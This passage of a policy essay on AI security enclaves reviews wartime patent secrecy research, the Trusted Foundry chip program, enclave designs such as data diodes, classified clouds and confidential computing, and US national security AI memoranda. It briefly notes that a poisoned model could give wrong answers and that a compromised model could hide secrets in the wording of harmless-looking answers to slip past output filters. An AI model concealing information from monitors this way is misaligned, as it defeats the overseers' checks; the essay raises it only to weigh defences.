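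Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because the reviewers chose the important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. An invention could therefore lose much of its influence to secrecy and still be cited more often than average.

The end of the war offers a way around this problem. On November 30, 1945, the patent office canceled nearly all the remaining orders at once. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. (Gross leaves out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they stayed secret much longer.) The length of secrecy therefore depended on when someone applied, not on the quality of the invention. Someone who applied in 1940 might have waited five years, while someone who applied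 in the spring of 1945 waited only months.

Gross compares secret patents with public ones in the same technical class and filing year, then checks how the difference changes between the 1940 and 1945 filings. If secrecy itself does harm, the early secret filings should do worse relative to public ones. The main measure is whether any later patent cites the invention. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, to identify earlier inventions similar to the new one. A citation therefore shows that someone later worked on something closely related, but not that they had read the earlier patent.

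The table separates contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research program, from everyone else. The last two columns show how much more likely patents were to be cited later, compared with secret patents filed in 1940, after adjusting for class and year.

| Year filed | Extra wait for a patent under secrecy | Change in chance of citation, non-contractors | Change in chance of citation, contractors |
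|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | Baseline | Baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | +2.6 points | −5.0 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | +4.8 points | −1.6 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +8.6 points | −4.0 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +6.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +12.9 points | −1.6 points |

Among non-contractors, secret patents filed in 1945 were 12.9 percentage points more likely to get a later citation than those filed in 1940. Gross describes this as a relative increase of nearly 15%, since about 86% of all non-contractor patents got at least one citation. Only the 1943 and 1945 differences are statistically distinguishable from zero, but shorter secrecy was generally associated with more follow-on work.

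Two checks make it more likely that secrecy was the cause. Patents that the reviewers considered but left public show no such pattern. Neither do inventors' citations of their own earlier patents, which makes sense because a secrecy order did not hide an invention from its inventor. But patents only began to list citations in February 1947, so Gross cannot see follow-on inventions patented before then.

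The loss faded over time. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap shrank for inventions filed after that. Gross interprets this as a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. Other inventors missed a round of improvements, but the ideas were not permanently lost.

### Effects on companies

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross's estimates imply that if a non-contractor's wartime patents in a field were all secret, it was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than if almost none were. Some of the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks reduced research is the better explanation, because the effect was strongest among small firms, while large firms would have been the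 most likely to switch from patents to trade secrets.

Wartime secrecy appears to have delayed new products at Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in five editions of Du Pont's catalog, from 1938 to 1956. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Du Pont may have held back its own inventions or been unable to license other people's. Competitors may have sold substitutes, so it is unclear how much customers lost.

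The secrecy orders did keep the inventions out of print. Gross tracked words that were new in the titles of secret patents through other patents and millions of scanned books. Before 1945, writers used these words no more or less than new words from ordinary patents. Their use jumped once the orders ended. We can't tell from this evidence whether foreign spies obtained the inventions anyway, and spying is the main worry about AI companies.

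Secrecy orders may have done little damage to American invention as a whole. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly before the war and kept growing quickly afterward, although Gross has no clean comparison group for them.

### Why did contractors lose so little?

Longer secrecy did not detectably reduce citations to OSRD contractors' patents. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss, but it does rule out one as large as the non-contractors'. Contractors also did not become significantly less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war.

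One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention, especially to military suppliers. Under the procedure described in a 1942 memo, the applicant had to explain why development or manufacture required the disclosure and vouch for the people who would receive it. An invention could then reach engineers able to improve it while remaining secret from the public.

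The other possible reason is that the government was paying for contractors' research and could use the results immediately. A company outside the program could not sell, license or discuss its invention, and had only a vague promise of compensation if the government used it. Gross's data cannot separate the two explanations. That would take records of which contractors asked for permission, to compare those who shared with those who did not.

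The two explanations have different implications for AI enclaves. If sharing protected the contractors, an enclave should lose less innovation when many vetted researchers from several organizations can exchange ideas inside it. Strict compartments, like those in RAND's level 5 or OpenAI's "tenting", would then sacrifice a lot of innovation, because they leave each team roughly where wartime non-contractors were. If the contractors were protected by having a customer, more internal exchange would help less. A company that uses its best model for its own research already has a customer, so it might continue to invest inside the enclave even with strict compartments.

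Under either explanation, the public still had to wait for contractors' inventions, even though those inventions recovered their influence after the war.

### How far the wartime results apply to AI

The secrecy orders mostly restricted what inventors could share with others. An inventor under an order could still read new patents and journals, buy new equipment and hire people. An enclave also restricts what comes in, and Gross's figures don't account for the effect of that. In this respect, they probably understate the harm an enclave would do to innovation.

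AI also advances faster. If better methods keep halving compute needs every eight months, those needs would halve almost four times during a delay of two and a half years, and outsiders who had to do without a method for that long could miss several rounds of improvements. But because the field moves quickly, they might also find the same method themselves within months, in which case secrecy would harm the public less and protect the owner for less time.

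Other differences make the wartime orders look harsher than an enclave. The patent office imposed the orders on inventors who had planned to publish and sell their inventions, and it withheld the patents that would have made selling worthwhile. AI companies keep much of their work secret by choice, and they can earn money from a model without publishing how they built it. A small company would be closer to the position of the wartime inventors if the government classified its main research method without offering it a contract.

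### The Pentagon's trusted chips

The Trusted Foundry program is a better guide to inward flow. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Pentagon and the NSA started the program in 2004 because chip manufacturing was moving to Asia, and they feared that a foreign factory might insert malicious circuits or steal secret designs. Mak (2015), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that the program aimed to keep out malicious content and protect critical information. Suppliers had to obtain security clearances for their buildings and staff.

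At first, the program gave the government access to advanced chips through a contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could meet its needs. By August 2014 the Pentagon had approved 63 other suppliers, but none offered leading-edge chips, so defense contractors made little use of them. The strategy covered tampering and theft but not the risk of depending on one company. In July 2015, IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. GAO found no near-term alternative.

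The Pentagon had little power to change this. A leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. Manufacturers recovered that money by selling huge numbers of chips for consumer electronics. The Pentagon wanted small numbers of many unusual chips, some for weapons that would stay in service for decades. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude that neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers can maintain their own state-of-the-art factories.

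Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2015, GAO counted anything at 90 nanometers or below as leading-edge. That was generous, because commercial factories had introduced 90-nanometer chips about a decade earlier. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that the government's one trusted leading-edge factory could not make chips below 32 nanometers in 2017. The limit for "secure" American production later reached 14 nanometers. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* reports that it looked likely to stay there after GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometer process on hold.

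In *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, Porter (2019), then the Pentagon's second-ranking research official, called for an end to "failed approaches of locking down everything within physically protected enclaves". She estimated that moving from 130-nanometer to 10-nanometer chips improved performance 5 to 10 times. She argued that security measures that tied the military to old technology did not make it secure.

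Mark Lewis, another senior research official, said in 2020 that the trusted foundry model had failed. DefenceTalk reported that companies following the model's rules could not make a business case for doing so and stopped investing, and that some of their chips were two generations behind commercial ones. Lewis also thought guarded factories gave less protection than they seemed to. FedScoop quotes him saying that the biggest threats often came from "the people inside the fence line".

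The replacement, called quantifiable assurance, is meant to let the military buy chips from ordinary commercial factories and use data to check that they are sound. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* reprints a congressional committee's description of the plan, which was to work with leading chipmakers, measure how well their existing processes protect designs, and turn those processes into standards. An independent panel later recommended spending more on quantifiable assurance and less on trusted foundries, because quantifiable assurance addresses some of the riskiest stages, such as design and packaging, while a trusted foundry addresses some of the least risky. But the panel found that the work on quantifiable assurance lacked money and a roadmap, according to Breaking Defense.

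"Failed" may be too strong a word, since Porter and Lewis were promoting the alternative and the Pentagon has kept the old program. GlobalFoundries has since won a third ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. Trusted factories were also never the military's main source of chips. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that most of the microelectronics in Pentagon systems are commercial products, and that the department makes most of its purchases outside the trusted supply chain. The program supplied secure chips for particular uses but did not keep them at the commercial frontier.

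### Are models like chips?

A government that built its own frontier model would face much the same economics as a trusted foundry, with few users to share a rising fixed cost. Depending on one supplier was also a weakness for both chips and AI models, as the loss of IBM and the dispute with Anthropic showed.

The comparison works less well for an agency that uses copies of commercial models, because a developer can copy a model's weights in hours but can't duplicate a chip factory that quickly. A secure enclave can therefore run the same model that commercial customers use, and it need not lag by two chip generations, which usually means several years. The agency still needs recent chips to run the model.

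A commercial AI model may also be harder to check than a commercial chip. Quantifiable assurance depends on checking that a chip does what its designers intended and nothing else. Engineers can compare a chip with its design, but a model's behavior comes from training, so they have no equivalent design to check it against. Until poisoned training data becomes easier to detect, the government has less reason to trust an outside model on tests alone and more reason to limit the damage a bad one could do. An enclave can limit that damage while still running commercial models.

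### Open calls for ideas

A military that depends on commercial technology has to find out what companies can offer. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in an Air Force program that funds research by small businesses.

In the program's conventional competitions, the Air Force describes exactly what it wants. For example, it once asked for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018, it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The two types ran at the same time and used the same review process.

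Winners usually differ from losers in ways that would lead to success anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the value of an award. Howell and colleagues therefore focused on firms near the cutoff. Several officials score each proposal independently, and the Air Force funds proposals from the top of the ranking until the money runs out. If it can afford 20 awards, the firms ranked 20th and 21st may be almost equally good, but only one gets the money. If firms just above the cutoff are later more successful than firms just below it, the award is probably the reason. The main sample included 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

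Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, venture capital funding by 12 points, and a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they were worth about $150,000 each and open awards only about $50,000. Conventional awards did seem to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same program, which the Pentagon regards as a problem because some companies rely on small research awards and never sell a product.

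The 11.4-point estimate has a wide margin of error, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The difference between the two types of award is more reliable, because it persisted in many variations of the analysis.

Open competitions also attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might have explained the results. Two further tests suggest that openness itself mattered. Among the conventional competitions, winners of the less specific ones later patented more than winners of the narrow ones. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture funding in this group was no longer statistically clear after adjustment for the firms' age, size and technology.

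The study compares two public ways of asking for ideas. None of the awards in this program was classified, so the study does not test secrecy and is only indirectly relevant to enclaves. Howell and colleagues think open competitions worked because companies offered useful technology that the military had not known about. Officials who work behind a barrier may know even less about what is available, and a detailed list of requirements would limit them to what they can already imagine.

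An open call is harder to run for classified work, though, because a company can't easily suggest a solution to a problem it isn't allowed to hear about. The firms in the study were also small, averaging about 20 employees. A $50,000 award might help a start-up that builds software around AI models, but it would make no difference to a company that trains frontier models.

### Does defense research draw in private money?

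Government-funded research might discourage companies from doing their own, either because they can wait for the public results or because the government hires the people they need. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public research makes private research more attractive, for instance by solving a basic problem so that companies can build on the solution.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested this with data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms. Governments may direct money to industries that are already growing, which would make public funding look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, the researchers used predicted changes in defense research budgets, which depend less on how any one industry is doing.

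They found that when government funding for research rose by 10%, privately funded research in the same industry or firm rose by 5% to 6% on average, an effect called crowding in. For example, if a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $400 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend an extra $20 million to $24 million. The additional private research also raised productivity.

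These results suggest that military research benefits the civilian economy, but they don't show that secret research has the same benefits. The estimates combine open and classified work, and most of the gains could come from the open part. Even completely secret spending might draw in some private money, because a company that expects a large defense contract has reason to invest in advance. But secret spending would do less for companies that never see the results.

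AI may also respond differently to public money than the average industry does. Extra money can increase research only if there are people and machines to do it. When experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce, a large government project may take them from companies, as Frazier fears, which makes crowding out more likely.

Moretti and colleagues also found that when one country's government spent more on research in an industry, companies in that industry abroad increased their own research. Most OECD countries are friendly to the United States, so this finding mainly describes gains to allies. An enclave meant to keep American AI research from China would probably deny allied companies many of these gains, unless their governments could get access.

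## Can an enclave let commercial progress in without letting secrets out?

AI models are easy to copy, so an agency could in principle have the latest one while keeping its secrets. Several designs are meant to achieve this, and they differ in what crosses the barrier and whom the agency has to trust.

| Design | What enters | What leaves | Who operates it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
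| One-way import | Models, software, documents | Nothing over that link | The agency or company inside | Harmful files can enter, and answers need another way out |
| Vendor-run classified cloud | The vendor's chips, software and models | Results, over approved networks | The vendor | Dependence on the vendor, slow clearances |
| Protected areas inside chips | Encrypted models and questions | Encrypted answers | Any data center with suitable chips | Physical attacks |
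| Lookup in secret files | A replaceable commercial model | Answers, to cleared users | The agency, often with a contractor | Missed documents, wrong permissions |
| Training on secret files | A copy of a commercial model | Answers, to cleared users | An accredited data center | Secrets reach the wrong users, and each new model needs retraining |

### One-way import

A data diode is typically a fiber-optic link with a transmitter outside the enclave and only a receiver inside. The inside end has no light source, so even an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave can't send anything back along the link.

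Suppose an agency wants a new model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. A computer outside the enclave downloads the weights, then sends them through a diode at 10 gigabits per second, and the transfer takes about 13 minutes. The receiving computer can't request missing pieces through a diode, as it would in an ordinary download, so the sender has to add spare data for repairs or send the whole file twice. Even then, the transfer takes less than half an hour. Testing and approval take far longer, so a faster diode would hardly shorten the lag.

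A diode does not make imported files safe. A poisoned model couldn't send secrets out over the diode, but it could still give wrong answers or damage files. The diode also blocks live services such as web search, which need to send a query out, so the agency has to import a whole library and search it inside the enclave.

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a terminal that runs its model on the device and receives data by broadcast or through a data diode, with no return path to any outside network. A broadcast reaches everybody, so the sender doesn't learn which documents a particular user reads. Srinivasan and Vasu's case for this is a formal argument that covers only the attackers they define, and they have filed a provisional patent application on parts of the design.

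One-way import may be enough for an analyst who reads answers on a screen inside the room. An inference center like the one RAND proposes also has to return answers to users elsewhere, so it needs an outgoing path. Two diodes in opposite directions make each path easier to check, but secrets can leave by the outgoing one if the check fails. According to NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, the strongest filters for this job are generally not available off the shelf. A compromised model's output would be especially hard to filter, since the model could hide a secret in the wording of a harmless-looking answer.

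### Commercial clouds in accredited buildings

An agency that imports models still needs chips and people to keep them running. It can buy the chips and hire the people itself, or let a commercial cloud company do this inside the barrier.

In 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a service of this kind, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, for defense contractors and research institutions with clearances. Contractors have generally had to build their own computer systems for classified programs. The new service has approval at IL6. According to Amazon, AWS manages the machines, and contractors connect over private lines from their existing secure buildings and pay only for what they use. They also get access to generative AI. Northrop Grumman, the first contractor to use it, would otherwise have spent months buying hardware for its initial job.

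AWS expects contractors to set up new classified environments in days rather than months, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). This is the seller's estimate, and it probably leaves out the time a contractor first needs to get government approvals and private lines. The savings from sharing infrastructure are easier to believe, because no single contractor is likely to build anything similar to what AWS plans. AWS intends to spend up to $50 billion on its government regions, including the secret and top-secret ones, and aims for 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity.

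CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading AI companies, wants to serve intelligence agencies too. In July it announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos to run its cloud in data centers accredited as SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the sealed spaces where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. CoreWeave (2026) plans to provide the computing infrastructure, storage and software for training and inference. Leidos would support accreditation, run cyber operations and fit the system to each agency's work.

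The two companies intend to use the same technology as the most advanced commercial AI systems, which would make it easier to bring in commercial improvements. This is still only a plan, with no announced site or opening date, and how much computing they install will depend partly on federal budgets.

Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, identifies clearance, rather than chips, as the constraint. Customers face it too. AWS says companies can now get into classified facilities connected to its top-secret cloud in weeks rather than years, but only once they have been approved. In September, the Pentagon announced a Secure Space Network to give companies in more regions access to accredited workspaces. A company still needs a facility security clearance to do classified work in one, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. A start-up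 may therefore wait longer for clearance than for computing power.

The vendor is the main weakness of these clouds. A bribed administrator might be able to reach several customers' secrets, and a flaw in the vendor's commercial software probably exists in the classified copy too. Customers could also find it hard to leave. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon decided that it needed several suppliers of models, but if those models all ran on one company's cloud, the Pentagon would still depend on that company.

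### Protected areas inside chips

Some chips have protected areas that reduce how much a customer has to trust the data center's operator. When such a chip starts up, it records measurements of its own software and signs them with a key stored in the hardware. The customer's computer checks the signature before it sends anything secret. If everything matches, it sends encrypted data that only the chip can decrypt and gets an encrypted answer back. The operator sees only encrypted data.

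The security company Irregular describes the goal as a cloud service in which no party has to trust another with its confidential information. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Irregular and Anthropic published together, sets out principles for protecting the user's questions and answers, the model's weights, or both. Protecting both could help in a case like the NSA's use of Mythos, where each side has secrets to keep from the other.

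The chip's signature shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. If an approved program has a bug that copies questions into an unprotected log, the chip will still produce a valid signature for it. Anthropic's paper therefore treats the place where engineers write and build this software as part of the system.

A bigger gap is that commercial chips are not built to withstand physical attack. An attacker with access to the machine might open the chip's packaging and probe its circuits, or pick up signals the chip gives off. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warned in 2025 that leading AI chips were very vulnerable to invasive attacks. It suggested a government prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that don't slow the chips much.

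The operator of a data center has this kind of access, so chip-level protection works better against a curious or careless operator than against one whose technicians work for a foreign intelligence service. A company worried about that kind of attacker still needs guards and a secure building.

Developers also use chips from several manufacturers, each with its own security design. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that a thief can therefore target whichever chip or data center has the weakest protection.

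*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a stronger version, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It would leave out general-purpose software and accept only a few kinds of request, mainly for inference. That would give an attacker fewer ways to attack it, but a new type of model might need a new device.

Chip-level protection also takes time, because the system has to encrypt and decrypt data at the boundary. Suppose a job normally spends a fraction f of its time moving data across the boundary, and protection makes those transfers k times as slow. The whole job then takes

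1 + f × (k − 1)

times as long, if the transfers don't overlap with other work. With k = 2, a job that spends 3% of its time on transfers becomes 3% slower, and one that spends 40% becomes 40% slower.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the slowdown clearly depends on the work. Once the weights are loaded, a chatbot moves little more than a question and an answer. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and under the SL5 draft those links must be encrypted too. A slowdown measured on one chip answering short questions would therefore be a poor guide to how much protection would slow a training run. IFP also judged in 2025 that the available protection worked for a rack of servers but was not yet robust enough for an entire cluster.

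### Looking up secrets or training on them

Once a commercial model is inside the enclave, the agency has to decide how the model will use secret files. It can search the files for relevant passages and include those passages with each question, or it can train the model on the files.

The lookup method is called retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. Her software searches a private library of documents she is cleared to read, then passes the relevant passages and her question to a commercial model on secure servers. The model uses them to write an answer, and many systems erase the session afterward. If she asks for secrets about China, she gets none, because her library has no such documents and the model never trained on any.

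Lookup leaves the weights unchanged, so when a better commercial model arrives, the agency can connect it to the same library, though it still has to test the combination. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week, which makes easy replacement valuable. The agency can also withdraw a document by deleting it from the library. But the answers still contain secrets, so they need as much protection as the documents.

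Lookup is limited because it gives the model only what the search finds. If a report refers to a ship by a code name and the search misses that report, the analyst gets the wrong count. Lookup is also a poor way to teach a skill. A model that can't interpret radar images probably won't learn how from a few examples attached to a question.

Many officials already use such systems. In April, 14,000 teams across 27 agencies subscribed to Ask Sage, a platform that can search an agency's restricted data. But much of German's article relies on executives who sell lookup systems and so have an interest in stressing the dangers of training.

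In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was also considering letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centers, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to first test the idea on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

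OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reprints the opening of the original report, which describes plans under discussion. This is evidence of what officials wanted, not evidence that any company had started training.

Training on secret files puts some of their contents into the weights. A user might find a prompt that makes the model repeat a passage, so the agency has to guard the weights as closely as the most secret file it used. The weights can't go back to the developer, and even inside the enclave the agency has to limit who can use the model. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares files for lookup, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst shares a model trained on all the agency's secrets.

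The agency could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but it might need many. Ten compartments of secret data allow 1,023 possible combinations of access (2^10 − 1). The agency would never need most of them, but even 50 combinations would mean 50 models to train, test and store. A lookup system can serve all these users with one model, as long as it has the right permissions for each user.

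Training a model on secret files also makes it harder to keep up with commercial releases. Suppose an agency can install a new model one month after its release, but needs another three months to train and test it. If capability doubles every four months, the best commercial model will be about 1.2 times as capable as the agency's after one month and twice as capable after four. The agency would also have to repeat the training whenever it changed suppliers. If Claude had been trained on years of intelligence reports, replacing it would probably have taken even longer.

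The Pentagon's planned test on unclassified images could show whether it needs to take these risks. If a model can learn to recognize ships from commercial satellite pictures, the agency can teach it that skill openly and keep secret information, such as where particular ships are, in a library. Training on secret data would then make sense mainly for skills a model can't learn from public data.

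### The Energy Department's three tiers

The Energy Department's national laboratories face the same choice with decades of nuclear and fusion data. Staff discussed one solution at a 2026 conference, in connection with the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Lee, in *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, describes a design with three tiers:

- The "Vault" holds the original data behind an air gap. Nobody can alter the data, and AI systems never access it directly.
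- The "Reference Librarian" is a layer of software that keeps track of what data exists, checks each user's permissions and releases only what that user may see.
- The "Scholar" is the AI model, which works only with what the Librarian releases.

Suppose a physicist asks whether anyone has tried a particular fusion experiment. The Librarian checks her clearance and her need to know, then gives the Scholar only the results she is allowed to see. The laboratory can replace the Scholar with a newer commercial model without changing the Vault. If the Scholar is hacked, it can leak only what it has received.

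Most of the difficulty is in the middle tier. The Librarian can't apply the rules unless every item has an accurate, machine-readable label. Lee reports that the archives contain decades of data with inconsistent, outdated or missing labels. The Trusted Data Format can attach access rules to each item, but someone still has to decide the rules. Labeling an archive of 10 million items at two minutes each would take about 185 person-years. An AI system could do it faster, but it would have to read the Vault, which the design doesn't allow.

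The labels also depend on rules that differ between laboratories. Lee says the laboratories have no common vocabulary for defining terms or for classifying information by how secret it is. The Librarian also must not reveal that some datasets exist. If it returns "access denied" for one question and "nothing found" for another, a user can work out which secret projects are real.

If the laboratories also train a model on their combined data, they will have to settle who owns the model, since one laboratory may have provided data, another organization the computers and a government office the money. Lee recommends agreeing on ownership before anyone builds the system. His account is a contractor's summary of a panel discussion, so the Energy Department may build something different.

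Some of the computing is already in place. In June, NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for secret nuclear data, built with AWS (NNSA, 2026). The cloud will connect NNSA's laboratories and factories and run the agency's first Genesis projects. NNSA did not describe it in terms of the three tiers. The wider Genesis platform was still at an early stage in July, when NIST scheduled a talk on building its "Minimum Viable Product".

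### Building SL5 now and activating it later

A company worried that SL5 would slow its research could prepare for it now and adopt it later, relying on the SL5 Task Force's goal of making the switch possible within six months. Until then, it could use a shielded building with suitable chips as an ordinary data center, with normal internet access. It would pay for construction early but avoid most of the lost research time. If strict security slowed research by 10%, waiting three years to activate it would save 3.6 months of progress.

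Some parts can't wait for the decision, including talks with chipmakers about security features. AI data centers are also going up quickly. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that the US companies building them increased their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and that these centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

Delayed activation does not prevent earlier theft. A spy who copies a research method a month before activation keeps it, and one who hides a device in the building during construction may still have access afterward. Companies therefore need to control construction and hardware purchases from the start, even if they leave the network open.

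AI capability can also grow a lot in the six months a company needs to activate SL5. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in that time. At the faster doubling time of 2.1 months, it grows sevenfold. A company that waits until it has a model worth stealing will be too late to protect that model, and possibly its successor. It has to decide to activate SL5 while its best model is much weaker, when the danger is less obvious and competitors are still working without restrictions.

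A company could reduce the temptation to delay by committing in advance to a trigger, such as a model that can do a certain share of the company's research. The SL5 draft already applies its strictest rules to models that pass capability thresholds, but the company sets those thresholds and can raise them. Security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but it does not commit either company to activating SL5.

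### Faster permits in exchange for security

The government could also offer companies incentives to improve security. In 2025, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" in response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy. These would be regions where companies could quickly build AI data centers of at least 5 gigawatts, nearly four times the AI capacity that AWS is aiming for across all its government regions. The government would speed up permits, help finance power plants and give the projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines. In return, companies would have to meet security requirements.

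Like Nevo, IFP expects companies in a race to underinvest in security. If only the secure sites get power quickly, a company may be able to accept stricter rules and still keep up with its competitors. IFP would start with existing government standards, but it considers them inadequate against the most capable attackers, so it wants the government to help with security design, staff screening and test attacks. It also recommends a pilot of a highly secure data center, because existing classified ones were not built for the performance and scale AI needs.

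The draft SL5 standard makes it very hard to train one model across several sites, so a company needs a lot of power in one place, which the zones could provide. But a site that large is also an attractive target for sabotage. And faster permits may come from shorter environmental reviews and less local control, which shifts some of the burden of security onto the people who live nearby.

Companies have little reason to accept extra rules in a zone if permits and power are easy to get elsewhere, as could happen if the government speeds up approval for every data center. Enforcement is also difficult, because the company gets its main benefit early but has to keep up the security for years. Once a 5-gigawatt data center is running, the government may be reluctant to close it over a missed security requirement. The government would have more influence if it released power or financing in stages,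 after inspectors had tested each part of the site.

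## How have governments weighed secure facilities against commercial access?

The United States has issued four major policies on this question since October 2024. Each calls for both secure computing and good access to commercial AI. Over time, the government has set deadlines for access, but most of the secure computing is still only planned.

### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum on AI, later known as NSM-25, in October 2024. It applied mainly to government agencies rather than companies, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

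The memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to "consider the applicability of large-scale AI to their mission" whenever they built or renovated computing centers. Where it made sense, they were to build centers that could run frontier models. The instruction was mild, since it didn't specify a number of sites, a budget or a level of security.

On access, it asked for simpler purchasing rules, so that companies without experienced contracting staff could compete and the government could choose from a wide range of AI systems. It also called for a research program that would have shared computing power and data with universities and nonprofits. On security, it promised developers government help against foreign spies. A companion document banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of others.

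### Standards for buildings and a deadline for models

President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission puts the number of federal actions in the plan at nearly a hundred. One section says data centers for military and intelligence use must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is very close to RAND's definition of SL5.

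The plan recommends new technical standards for these centers, with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST in charge. It also directs agencies to adopt "classified compute environments" faster. A year later, NIST still found no such standards, so an agency that wanted to build a center had no official specification to give a contractor.

Another recommendation was for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. This would help with unclassified work, but a provider can't make an ordinary data center suitable for classified work during a crisis, because somebody has to pay for the shielding and cleared staff beforehand.

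The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 was much more specific about access. Hegseth told his AI office to arrange deliveries so that the military could deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and he made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, a 30-day lag means that the newest commercial models can complete tasks only about 1.2 times as long as the military's models can.

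Because the deadline counts from public release, the rule doesn't cover a model that its developer keeps private, which may be the one an intelligence agency wants most. The rule also favors large suppliers, because a start-up with a better model may have no accredited cloud to put it on. A single deadline is far easier to meet on an unclassified portal than on a secret network, so officials could report success while analysts with the most sensitive work were still waiting for access.

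According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people want. That judgment may be reasonable for a chatbot that drafts shipping plans, since a user will probably notice a bad plan. It is harder to defend for a model that searches intercepted calls, because an analyst may never find out what the model missed.

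### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, which rescinded the 2024 memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, extending the push for new models well beyond the military. Agencies are to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay", but the memorandum gives no figure like the Pentagon's 30 days.

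The memorandum also makes commercial AI the default. Agencies "shall adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" from suppliers "large and small". Where a commercial product is "not appropriate due to security or mission limitations", they "may" customize one or develop AI themselves. The memorandum doesn't specify who decides that a product is inappropriate, or what evidence they need. An agency that prefers to build its own tools could probably find a security reason for doing so.

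Most of the specific orders had deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Instruction | Due in 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities | September 3 | Access and security |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | Oversight |
| Classified annex | September 3 | Not public |
| Purchasing changes to bring in the latest models from several vendors | October 3 | Access |
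| Joint exchanges of data and models across enclaves | October 3 | Access |
| Partnerships to help companies secure their AI | October 3 | Security |
| Strategy with baseline AI security practices | October 3 | Security |
| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3 | Access and security |

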